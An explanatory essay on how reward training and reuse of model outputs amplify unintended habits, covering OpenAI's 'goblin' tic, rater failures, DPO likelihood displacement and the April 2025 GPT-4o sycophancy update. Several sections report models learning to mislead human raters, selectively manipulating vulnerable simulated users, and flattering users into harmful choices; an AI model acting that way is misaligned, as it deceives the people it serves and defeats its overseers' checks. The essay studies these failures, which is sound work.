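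Selection gives the drift a direction. If the developer keeps answers with a feature w times as often as answers without it, each generation multiplies the odds of the feature by w. Suppose a person or a reward model picks one of K answers, each with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the answer's reward. When K is large, w is exp(reward gap). Growth is slower when K is 2, and a rare feature can at most double in each generation, because a pair of answers is only about twice as likely as a single answer to contain it. With a reward gap of 0.4, ten generations take a feature from 1% to 36% if K is large, and to 6% if K is 2.

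Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that repeated retraining on selected samples maximises the expected score, even though the training data contain no scores or rejected answers. If the scores favour an unintended feature, retraining maximises that feature too.

### The goblin case

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) traces one habit through several generations of the company's models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem especially alarming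 at the time.

The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found most of them in responses written with the "Nerdy" personality, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) described a playful, wise mentor. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with that personality as without it.

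OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts from the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the rollouts with creature words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Some retellings misstate this figure. Particle News, for example, reports that the reward favoured creature words in 76.2% "of its dataset", but the figure is a share of datasets, not of answers. A dataset is included however small the difference in score, so the figure doesn't show how large the difference was.

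The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creature words also became more common without it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. OpenAI concludes that the habit probably transferred from the Nerdy training to everything else, and describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
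3. The word appears more often in rollouts.
4. Developers use rollouts for SFT.
5. The model produces the word even more readily.

A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

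### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

OpenAI measured how often and where the words appeared, how the Nerdy reward scored them, and how their use rose during training. The causal links between these findings are inferences, and some are better supported than others.

The audit shows that answers with creature words scored higher, but those answers probably differed from the others in other ways too. An answer that mentions a goblin is likely to be more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. The answers mentioning "AI" in Hahm and colleagues' experiment had the same ambiguity. Removing the goblin from an answer and scoring it again would show how much the word itself raised the score. Training would make creature words more common whether the higher scores came from the words or from the playfulness.

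One would expect the parallel rise if training multiplied the odds of a creature word by the same factor whatever the prompt. For instance, if mentions rose from 1% to 3% of Nerdy answers, they would rise from about 0.013% to 0.038% of the others, leaving the 78-fold ratio unchanged. The concentration of goblins in Nerdy answers would then have to come from the wording of the prompt or from earlier training.

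Transfer is a plausible explanation for the parallel rise, but another reward in the same run could have favoured a playful style under every prompt. Repeating the run without the Nerdy reward would test this, but OpenAI reports no such run. The evidence for the last two steps of the loop is weaker. OpenAI found the words in "many" SFT examples, but the post gives no total and no comparison with earlier models' data, so the search doesn't show how much training on these examples increased the model's use of the words.

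Mentions also fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. This drop is weak evidence about training because, given the shares above, moving Nerdy users to the ordinary prompt would cut mentions by about two thirds without any change to the model.

It is also unclear whether people's ratings played any part. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) attributes the high scores to human evaluators. OpenAI's post doesn't specify whether the Nerdy reward came from human comparisons, a language model applying written criteria, or something else. If no human ratings were involved, the case still shows how a reward can spread a habit, but it isn't RLHF in the strict sense.

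### A habit learned under one prompt

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a habit learned under one prompt appears under others, using mentions of goblins as the habit. They told Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to answer ordinary questions as a nerdy, playful mentor and always include a goblin, then kept only the answers that included one. They fine-tuned models on these answers, using one system prompt per training stage, and counted goblin mentions under that prompt and many others.

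| Training | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" (Qwen3-4B) | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| "You are a helpful assistant" (Llama-3.1-8B) | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Persona prompts | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompts | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The habit spread widely when the model learned it under a generic prompt, but hardly at all when it learned it under a persona. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because a language model has a default persona that influences its answers in every context. On this account, training under a prompt that evokes a persona close to the default changes behaviour everywhere, while training under a distant persona changes it mainly for that persona.

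A broader test compared the model's internal activity under each system prompt with its activity under no system prompt. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four behaviours, habits stayed more confined to the training prompt when activity under that prompt differed more from activity without one. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The last row of the table shows that training history also matters. The stage without a system prompt had alone put goblins in 46.4% of answers under the other prompts, which accounts for much of the 68.0%. The persona stage then added about 22 percentage points under those prompts, though it never used them in training. Without the earlier stage, the same persona training left the rate under those prompts at 0.4%.

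One of the personas was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. When the model learned about goblins only with that sentence in its prompt, it mentioned them 61.9 percentage points more often with the sentence than without it. This seems at first to contradict OpenAI's account, in which a reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt also affected responses without that prompt.

The two findings may be compatible, because OpenAI reported relative increases. If an untrained model mentioned goblins in 0.01% of its answers, a rate of 0.4% would be a 40-fold increase, which users of a popular product might well notice. In this experiment, goblins were also about 160 times as common under the persona prompts as elsewhere, so the 78-fold ratio in ChatGPT is not evidence of unusually wide transfer.

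OpenAI's models may also have had the kind of training history that makes a habit spread. Creature words had been getting more common since GPT-5.1, and later SFT data contained many of them. If some of those examples came without the Nerdy prompt, they would have acted like the earlier stage in the experiment and made the habit spread further from later Nerdy training. This is only an analogy, because Zhao and colleagues used SFT on answers that all contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI describes reinforcement learning with a reward that tended to favour such answers.

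### Training models on their predecessors' outputs

The strongest evidence against the idea that reuse alone makes habits grow is in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026). An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues trained models to have one of seven traits: mystical bliss, misalignment, hopelessness, superstitious optimism (which they call "lucky"), sycophancy, misanthropy and pessimism about NVIDIA's shares. They then trained a series of models, each on the previous model's outputs.

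GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above that of the seed model, which they originally trained to have the trait.

In the main SFT experiments, each cycle restarted from the original model, so a trait could carry over only through the training examples. Traits mostly faded or held steady. The lucky trait grew when the seed model was trained on 24 examples and each later cycle used 30 or 40. With 26 seed examples instead of 24, it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Bliss stayed at about the same level with larger samples of 250 or 1,000 examples per cycle, and with enough data it lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing.

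This is roughly what copying without selection should produce. In the cases of growth that the paper describes in detail, each cycle used between 30 and 70 examples, few enough for chance to change a trait substantially. Roe and colleagues also repeated their SFT runs with new random seeds. The trait was amplified in 43 of 170 repeats that kept the original seed model, but in only 1 of 170 when the seed model was also retrained.

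Hopelessness accounted for 36 of the 43, and more than half of its repeats amplified, so chance in the later cycles can't fully explain the result for that trait. The 1 in 170 figure probably makes amplification look more fragile than it is. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples took the seed model from barely showing the trait to showing it strongly. A retrained seed model therefore often lacked the trait, which left later cycles nothing to amplify.

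Models can also learn from their predecessors through text on the web. To simulate this, the researchers had each model write free-form documents from a neutral opening phrase and trained the next model on them. They used only three of the seven traits because the others were hard to define for documents. Of 270 runs, 12 amplified a trait: five for bliss, five for pessimism about NVIDIA and two for misalignment. In the clearest cases, the trait grew with 30 documents per cycle but not with 50. These cases were somewhat more robust than the SFT ones, since several recurred when the researchers changed the batch size or learning rate.

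Training directly on comparisons, with DPO, gave a different result. In each cycle, the winning answers came from the latest model and the losing answers from the original one. The set-up assumes that users always prefer the newer model, so nobody judged the answers. Each cycle started from the latest model and penalised only movement away from it. Bliss grew strongly, the lucky trait grew in most settings, misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment barely grew.

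This design itself produces some growth because the latest model shows more of the trait than the original. Every batch of comparisons therefore favours the trait, and does so more clearly as the trait grows. But Roe and colleagues also found reliable growth when the losing answers came from the model two cycles back, which made the difference between winning and losing answers smaller.

When each cycle restarted from the original model, the same kind of comparisons produced almost no growth in the trait. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and in that case the trait stopped growing after the second cycle. To test whether continued training alone was enough to amplify the trait, the researchers trained a single model on its own documents without restarting it, and found no amplification.

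| What each cycle trains | Restarting from the original model | Continuing from the latest model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the latest model's documents | 12 of 270 runs amplified | No amplification |
| Preferring the latest model's answers | Almost no amplification | Reliable for bliss and lucky, weaker for the other two traits |

Reliable growth required both a preference and a way for each cycle to build on the last. Hopelessness was again an exception. Imitation without restarting amplified it in 16 of 30 repeats from the same seed models, slightly fewer than the 20 of 30 with restarts.

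When a trait grew through imitation, the answers usually became incoherent. The luckiest SFT model wrote little except emojis, and hopeless models repeated apologies. But sycophantic models stayed fluent and praised users for plans such as stopping their medication. GPT-4o-mini still rated most answers from continued DPO as coherent, though their sentences became much shorter by the fourth cycle. Roe and colleagues regard the loss of coherence as a natural defence because a developer would notice it. It offers little protection against a habit like the goblins, which can appear in an otherwise good answer.

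The experiments are also poorly suited to detecting such a habit. A test with 12 questions and a 15-point threshold would miss a word whose frequency tripled from 0.1% to 0.3% of answers. The models and datasets were small by the standards of a large developer, and the prompts were all single questions.

Some earlier work suggests otherwise. Roe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which GPT-2 became more politically biased when it was trained repeatedly on its own articles. They also cite a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues that repeated learning amplifies a model's existing biases. Ren and colleagues' own experiment used DPO, so it fits the view that growth needs a preference, but the GPT-2 result fits less easily.

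### What reuse adds to a reward

A more direct test of selection comes from *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, which studies how a trait passes from a judge, a model whose scores serve as the reward, to the policy. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which two judges scored every answer. The researchers split the reward into the average of the two scores, c, and half the difference between them, s, and trained on

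reward = c + α · s.

With α at 1, this is the ordinary reward, and the policy acquired the trait. With α at 0, the policy still learned the required format but not the trait. The part of the reward that carried the trait made up only a few percent of the reward's variance. In two set-ups, replacing the eight scores in each group with their ranks made no detectable difference, so the judge's ranking of the answers was enough to pass on the trait.

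Selection can therefore introduce a habit by itself, but reuse seldom enlarges one without selection. OpenAI's loop includes both selection and reuse. Suppose each generation of a model starts with SFT, where some of the examples are random rollouts from the previous generation. The rest are human-written answers, of which 0.1% mention goblins. Reinforcement learning then triples the odds that an answer mentions goblins.

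| Generation | No rollouts reused | 20% of examples are rollouts | 50% of examples are rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 2 | 0.30% | 0.42% | 0.60% |
| 3 | 0.30% | 0.49% | 1.04% |
| 4 | 0.30% | 0.53% | 1.69% |
| 5 | 0.30% | 0.56% | 2.63% |

While the word is rare, whether the habit levels off or keeps growing depends on the share of rollouts in the training examples multiplied by the factor from reinforcement learning. With 20% rollouts, this product is 0.6, and the habit levels off just below 0.6% of answers. With 50%, it is 1.5, and the habit keeps growing until about half of all answers mention goblins. The same reward can produce a small, stable habit or a runaway one, depending on how much of the model's output the developer reuses. Without the reward, the factor is 1, and the word stays in 0.1% of answers however many rollouts the developer reuses.

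Every generation starts from the same original model, as in the restarted DPO runs where the habit hardly grew. But here the SFT examples reintroduce the habit before reinforcement learning begins, so a restart doesn't remove it. If the developer also picks high-scoring rollouts as examples, selection acts twice in each generation and the habit grows faster.

GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even without the Nerdy personality. Reuse alone should not have caused an increase, apart from chance, so something probably favoured goblins during GPT-5.5's training. The Nerdy reward is the obvious candidate, though OpenAI doesn't specify whether GPT-5.5 trained on it, or for how long. Longer or stronger reinforcement learning on that reward could explain the increase even if no examples were reused.

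Later models are unlikely to show whether the reward or the creature words in the training data kept the habit growing. New models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on August 6, 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), and the April post has no figures for them. Even if goblins have become rare again, the cause would be unclear, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered those words out of the data as part of the same repair.

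## Why a negative rating can fail to correct the model

An objection to an answer can get lost at several points between the thumbs-down button and the model, even without a bug like the one that reversed the reward in 2019. For example, a user asks how to stop bread going stale, and the model praises the question and gives four bulleted tips. Three are sound, but the fourth is to keep the loaf in the fridge, where bread goes stale faster than on the counter. A keen baker gives the answer a thumbs-down.

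### Raters who miss the fault

Most readers won't know the fridge tip is wrong, so they have no reason to object. Training then treats it like the three good tips.

Training can also raise the share of errors that raters miss. Suppose 20% of a policy's answers contain an obvious error and 5% contain a hidden one. Raters mark down only the obvious errors, so those answers get a reward 2 points lower than the rest, and β is 0.5. After training, obvious errors appear in about 0.5% of answers and hidden ones in 6%. The policy makes far fewer errors, but raters now miss 93% of them instead of 20%.

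*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that raters missed more of a model's errors after RLHF, although its answers were hardly more accurate. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and 35 hired raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and they could run it.

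For the stories, the researchers trained one policy with a reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments. They trained another with a general reward model fitted to comparisons from ChatbotArena, a public site where people choose between models' answers. They rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

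| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The raters commented that the story models picked evidence selectively or made it up. The programs became harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually check for.

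Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of this may be due to major bugs in the training code. In the story task, the code gave the policy only a small fraction of each story and gave the reward models none of it. A policy trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can learn to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for the general reward model, accuracy rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. The original researchers reply that hurried human raters can't check a long text either, so a reward model with limited information is realistic.

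The human results are still good evidence that a model can learn arguments that mislead people, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model, because the story experiments gave the policy almost no honest way to raise its score.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found similar patterns in other settings. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

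*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes models trained on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who read a random sample of conversations would mostly have seen good behaviour. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in products.

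### Standards that move

The baker's thumbs-down also depends on what the baker has come to expect. When raters adjust to a changing policy, as they did with the 1-to-10 scores in 2019, their new expectations can do more than weaken a negative rating.

A rater might give a typical answer 5 out of 10, whatever typical answers are like at the time. Early in training, typical answers deserve a 5, and the rater gives a slightly worse one a 4. Later, typical answers have sunk to what would once have been a 3, but the rater has adjusted and gives them a 5. A reward model trained on both sets of scores learns that the later answers are one point better than the early answer that got a 4, when they are actually one point worse. It will then give higher scores for whatever habits the policy picked up in between.

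Comparisons avoid this problem because a rater applies the same strictness to both answers. But quality checks can still become outdated. Scale AI, which supplied the ratings to Ziegler and colleagues, tested its workers by mixing questions with agreed answers into the real ones. The test questions came from the reference model's output, so they became distinguishable from the real questions as the policy changed. A rater could do well on them without catching the policy's new faults.

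Comparisons also can't remove a change in raters' taste. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate how a small change might affect the reward. If a fifth of ratings come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a strongly validating answer, the overall preference for such answers rises by 3 points. A feature that would have won 50% of comparisons now wins 53%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. With a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds that the model produces the feature by 3.3.

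Recruiting more raters may add less information than it appears to. When raters fall into groups of n whose judgements correlate at c within each group, the standard correction divides the number of raters by 1 + (n − 1)c. For illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 would give about as much information as 48 independent raters. The paper's most direct prediction is that raters will increasingly prefer unconditional validation as they see more distressing material, but only companies with records of each rater's work could test it.

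There is better evidence that inconsistent judgement matters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues examined two RLHF datasets in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) and found that inconsistent raters' judgements lean in a particular direction instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's view of what was harmful on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Whether an answer gets a negative rating can therefore depend on which raters the developer keeps.

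### One mark for a whole answer

The baker objected to the fridge tip, but the thumbs-down also applies to the compliment, the list and the other three tips. A comparison between responses is no more specific. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that a comparison doesn't even let raters separate their own taste from what they think would be good for the public.

Suppose the developer pairs the baker's answer with a short, plain one that wins. The reward model adds up a weight for each feature, and all weights start at zero. Only the losing answer has a compliment, a list, extra length and the fridge tip. One training step lowers all four weights by the same amount, so the tip accounts for only a quarter of the drop in the answer's score. If the winning answer had contained the compliment instead, the same objection to the tip would have raised the weight for compliments.

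Ziegler and colleagues reported that their raters often had to choose between flawed summaries, such as one with an error and another that left out an important point. Even honest raters, including the researchers, found it hard to make such trade-offs consistently. The researchers suggested asking people to describe what was wrong or to propose a correction, because two people might disagree about a summary's worst problem but still accept that the other had found a real one.

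Raters can't always recover their reasons afterwards. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two answers and then explain their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One participant chose an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer instead, they praised it as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

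This suggests that developers can't treat a reason given on a later page as a reliable record of what a rater objected to. It doesn't show that the original choices were mistaken, since the swap came after them and ordinary rating software wouldn't make such a swap.

### Outvoted objections

The baker is also in a minority. Suppose 10% of raters know that the fridge tip is wrong and always reject the answer containing it, while the other 90% like having a fourth tip and choose that answer 60% of the time. The answer then wins 54% of comparisons. The reward gap is 0.16 in its favour, so training makes the bad tip more common.

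Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when ratings depend on what they call hidden context, which is information the reward model can't see, such as who the rater is. Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that don't discuss the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms the rest a great deal.

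Suppose that including the grant in an answer costs 80% of students 1 point of benefit and gives the other 20% 10 points. Including it benefits students by 1.2 points on average. But if every student chooses the answer that suits them, the answer with the grant loses 80% of comparisons and has a reward gap of −1.4. With β at 0.5, training divides the odds of including the grant by 16. A chatbot that mentioned the grant in half its answers before training would mention it in 6% afterward.

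Asking people for scores instead of comparisons could in principle prevent this. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model trained to predict numerical benefits learns their average, which here favours including the grant. But people would have to report their benefits on the same stable scale, and the raters in 2019 couldn't do that even for summaries.

With more than two possible answers, the one the majority prefers doesn't always get the highest reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their average chance of being preferred to the others, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

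For example, suppose 60% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats Y in 60% of comparisons. But X's average win rate is 60%, while Y's is 70% because everyone prefers Y to Z. The reward model therefore scores Y highest. If the policy stops writing Z, raters compare only X and Y, and X scores highest. The 40% who rank X last can keep it from scoring highest only while Z, which nobody ranks first, is still among the answers compared.

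Raters who understood this could exploit it. If the 60% pretended to prefer Z to Y, Y's average win rate would fall to 40%, and X would score highest even with Z in the pool. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

Minority views may also be harder for a model to learn. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites evidence that models systematically mispredict minority raters' choices even when they predict the majority's well, and argues that these raters disagree because their preferences really differ, not because they rate carelessly. The effects can accumulate, since a user may be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once.

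### Ratings that arrive too late

A negative rating can't affect a policy that has already finished training. When ratings are collected in batches between training runs, a policy that develops a new fault the reward model scores highly can repeat it until the run ends. By the next batch, nearly every answer may have the fault, so raters will rarely have an answer without it to choose instead.

Online collection shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. Ziegler and colleagues gathered ratings quickly at first and more slowly later, and refitted the reward model each time a set number of new ratings had arrived. If the last refit came with a twentieth of the ratings still to be collected, then under their schedule the policy would have done the final 22% of its training, or about 450,000 answers, against a fixed reward model. Ratings collected after that refit would have had no effect on training.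 The researchers also often discovered only after a run had finished, sometimes long after, that the quality of their ratings had slipped.

The delay is usually longer for a product. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly its first year, or about one every ten weeks. A thumbs-down given just after one update would probably not have affected the model until the next, unless somebody at the company acted on it sooner.

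### Objections with too little weight

Careless or inconsistent ratings shrink the reward gap. If raters reject a fault in 90% of comparisons, its reward gap is −2.2. If a sixth of all the labels are then reversed at random, raters appear to reject the fault only 77% of the time, and the gap shrinks to −1.2. With β at 0.5, training then divides the odds of the fault by 11 instead of 81.

A developer could easily overlook the change, because the reward model still puts the right answer first. Wu trained reward models on a public dataset with some labels deliberately reversed. The average difference in score between winning and losing answers halved when 16% of labels were reversed for the small model and 33% for the larger one. Yet reversing 10% lowered the small model's accuracy at picking the better answer by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing labels only for close pairs did far more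 damage than reversing the same number for clear ones.

As the labels got worse, scores also depended more on length. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half the labels reversed, which left no information in the labels. In best-of-N sampling, the scores from a reward model trained on those labels still rose steadily with N, although the chosen answers were no better than random ones.

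People may also agree less about bad answers than about good ones. In the survey by Hahm and colleagues, a participant's choice of the best of four answers matched GPT-4.1's in 54% of cases, while the choice of the worst matched in 42%. Chance agreement would be 25% for either choice.

A negative rating can also lose influence when a developer adds other rewards. Suppose one reward scores flattering answers 1 point below others, while a second, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, scores them 2 points above. If the rewards are weighted 0.8 and 0.2, flattering answers score 0.4 points lower overall. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, they score 0.2 points higher, even though neither reward's own scores have changed. If 10% of answers are flattering at first and β is 0.2, training reduces that share to 1.5% in the first case and raises it to 23% in the second.

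### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI believes that a shift of this kind made one version of GPT-4o sycophantic. The company released that version in ChatGPT over April 24 and 25, 2025. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's staff spent the weekend monitoring how people used the model and what they reported. By Sunday, they had concluded that its behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night they changed its system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

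OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29, 2025), attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), describes the training in more detail. OpenAI first fine-tunes a model on good answers from people or existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The relative weights of these rewards shape the model's final behaviour.

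The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

According to the same post, thumbs-down ratings are often useful because they usually mean that something went wrong. But user feedback as a whole can favour agreeable answers. A user who gets bad advice that feels supportive may press thumbs-up immediately and discover the harm much later or not at all.

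OpenAI's checks before the launch were mostly encouraging. Automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. These tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product. They therefore shared a weakness with the new reward, because an answer that pleased users at the time would do well on both.

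Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. The company released the update on the basis of the favourable numbers, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

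OpenAI's posts establish that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, that its training included the new reward, and that the launch tests missed the problem, but not that the new reward caused the sycophancy. The May post calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that the changes "may have played a part". It doesn't report the weights, the number of ratings or an experiment that repeated the training without the thumbs data. It also says that the memory feature worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect.

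The explanation is plausible, because a reward that favours agreement should produce more agreement. But several changes happened at the same time, and any of the others might have contributed as much or more.

### Probability that goes to the wrong answer

A negative rating may not make the bad answer much less likely. In some kinds of training, even a rating that does can make the model worse, because lowering the probability of one answer must raise the probability of others, and a comparison between answers doesn't directly control which ones.

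The problem is clearest in DPO, which has no separate reward model. Its loss depends on the ratio of the winning answer's probability to the losing answer's. Suppose both start at 10%. If the winner falls to 5% and the loser to 0.1%, the ratio rises from 1 to 50, so the loss falls as intended. But the model now gives the preferred answer half as often, and about 15% of its probability has moved to answers that weren't in the comparison.

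Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. Several earlier studies had found that preferred answers often become less likely during DPO, and attributed this to causes such as limited model capacity or the interaction of many training examples. Razin and colleagues showed that it happens even with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" as a reply to a statement, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

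Their analysis explains how this can happen. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with related meanings tend to have related lists. Training on a comparison pushes the model's internal state in the direction of the winner's list minus the loser's. In a simplified version, each word has one number that measures agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. If "No" wins against "Never", the difference is +1, so training pushes the model towards agreement.

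If the model starts with 80% on "No", 15% on "Never" and 5% on "Yes", a push of size 2 multiplies these probabilities by exp(−2), exp(−4) and exp(2). After the results are rescaled to add up to 100%, "Never" has fallen to 0.6%, as intended. But "No" has also fallen, to 23%, and "Yes" has risen to 77%.

When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. The comparisons that contributed most to this shift were those in which the model represented the two answers most similarly. Removing them prevented the fall, and worked better than adding a term to the loss that rewards imitating the preferred answer.

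Two answers that differ only in the fridge tip are ideal for teaching a reward model what the baker disliked, but in DPO, such a pair may be among the most likely to shift probability to unintended responses.

Training with a reward model gives some protection against displacement, because the policy keeps producing new answers as it trains. If "Yes" became more common, the reward model would score it, and training could make it less common again if the score was low. Razin and colleagues tested only methods that train directly on comparisons, using models with at most 8 billion parameters. Their experiments show that displacement can be severe, but not how common it is in the much larger models that companies now deploy.

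### Cases where negative ratings worked

Ratings can correct a policy quickly when the fault is easy to see. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories cheerfully with only 5,000 comparisons, all between samples from the original model. Raters then preferred the trained policy's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, and 20,000 comparisons made little difference. Raters had been told to choose the happiest continuation and could judge the mood of two dozen words at a glance, so the reward model had little to learn besides mood.

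Their summaries are a better test of fresh ratings. Raters preferred the policy whose reward model kept learning from the policy's latest output, and the researchers found that the policy trained only on old ratings often wrote inaccurate summaries. All four conditions seem to have held for accuracy. Raters had the source text beside a short summary, so they could find errors. Their instructions were to penalise information that wasn't in the text. New comparisons used summaries from the current policy, which gave the reward model examples of that policy's latest errors. The refitted reward model then scored the same policy while it was still training.

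The second condition failed for copying, however, because raters didn't mark it down. The ratings therefore helped make the summaries accurate but left them mostly copied.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of negative ratings, because each comparison can teach the reward model what raters like as well as what they dislike. Ziegler and colleagues also warn that workers from the same company supplied both the training ratings and the final evaluation. The results therefore show that the policy had learned to satisfy those raters, which isn't quite the same as writing good summaries. Fresh ratings also led to higher scores on an automatic measure of overlap with human-written summaries, by 28.7 to 25.6 for news articles but only 11.2 to 11.1 for Reddit posts. The researchers caution that even the larger difference may be mostly noise.

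The repaired version of the story experiment supports the first condition more directly. The reward model could not penalise a false claim about a story it had not been given. Once the policy and the reward model were both given the story, training made the answers more accurate. When a later test removed most of the text but kept the other improvements, accuracy dropped sharply.

Some user feedback may have helped cause the GPT-4o episode, but feedback after the launch also helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw the update within days. People at the company identified the fault and restored an older model, so the correction didn't depend on a reward model inferring what users had disliked.

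## What breaks the loop

Restoring an older model, as OpenAI did in April 2025, removes an unwanted behavior only after users have encountered it. Developers can also intervene earlier, by changing the training code, the reward model, the rounds of rating or the examples they reuse. Fixing a problem in one of these usually does little to fix problems in the others.

### Catching a reversed reward

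A developer can easily detect a reversed reward sign before a run by taking 100 prompts, each with one plainly good answer and one plainly bad one, and checking which answer training would reward more. If the reward model ranks three in four pairs correctly, the good answer gets the higher reward in about 75 pairs when the sign is right and in about 25 when it is reversed. Random variation would almost never make one case look like the other.

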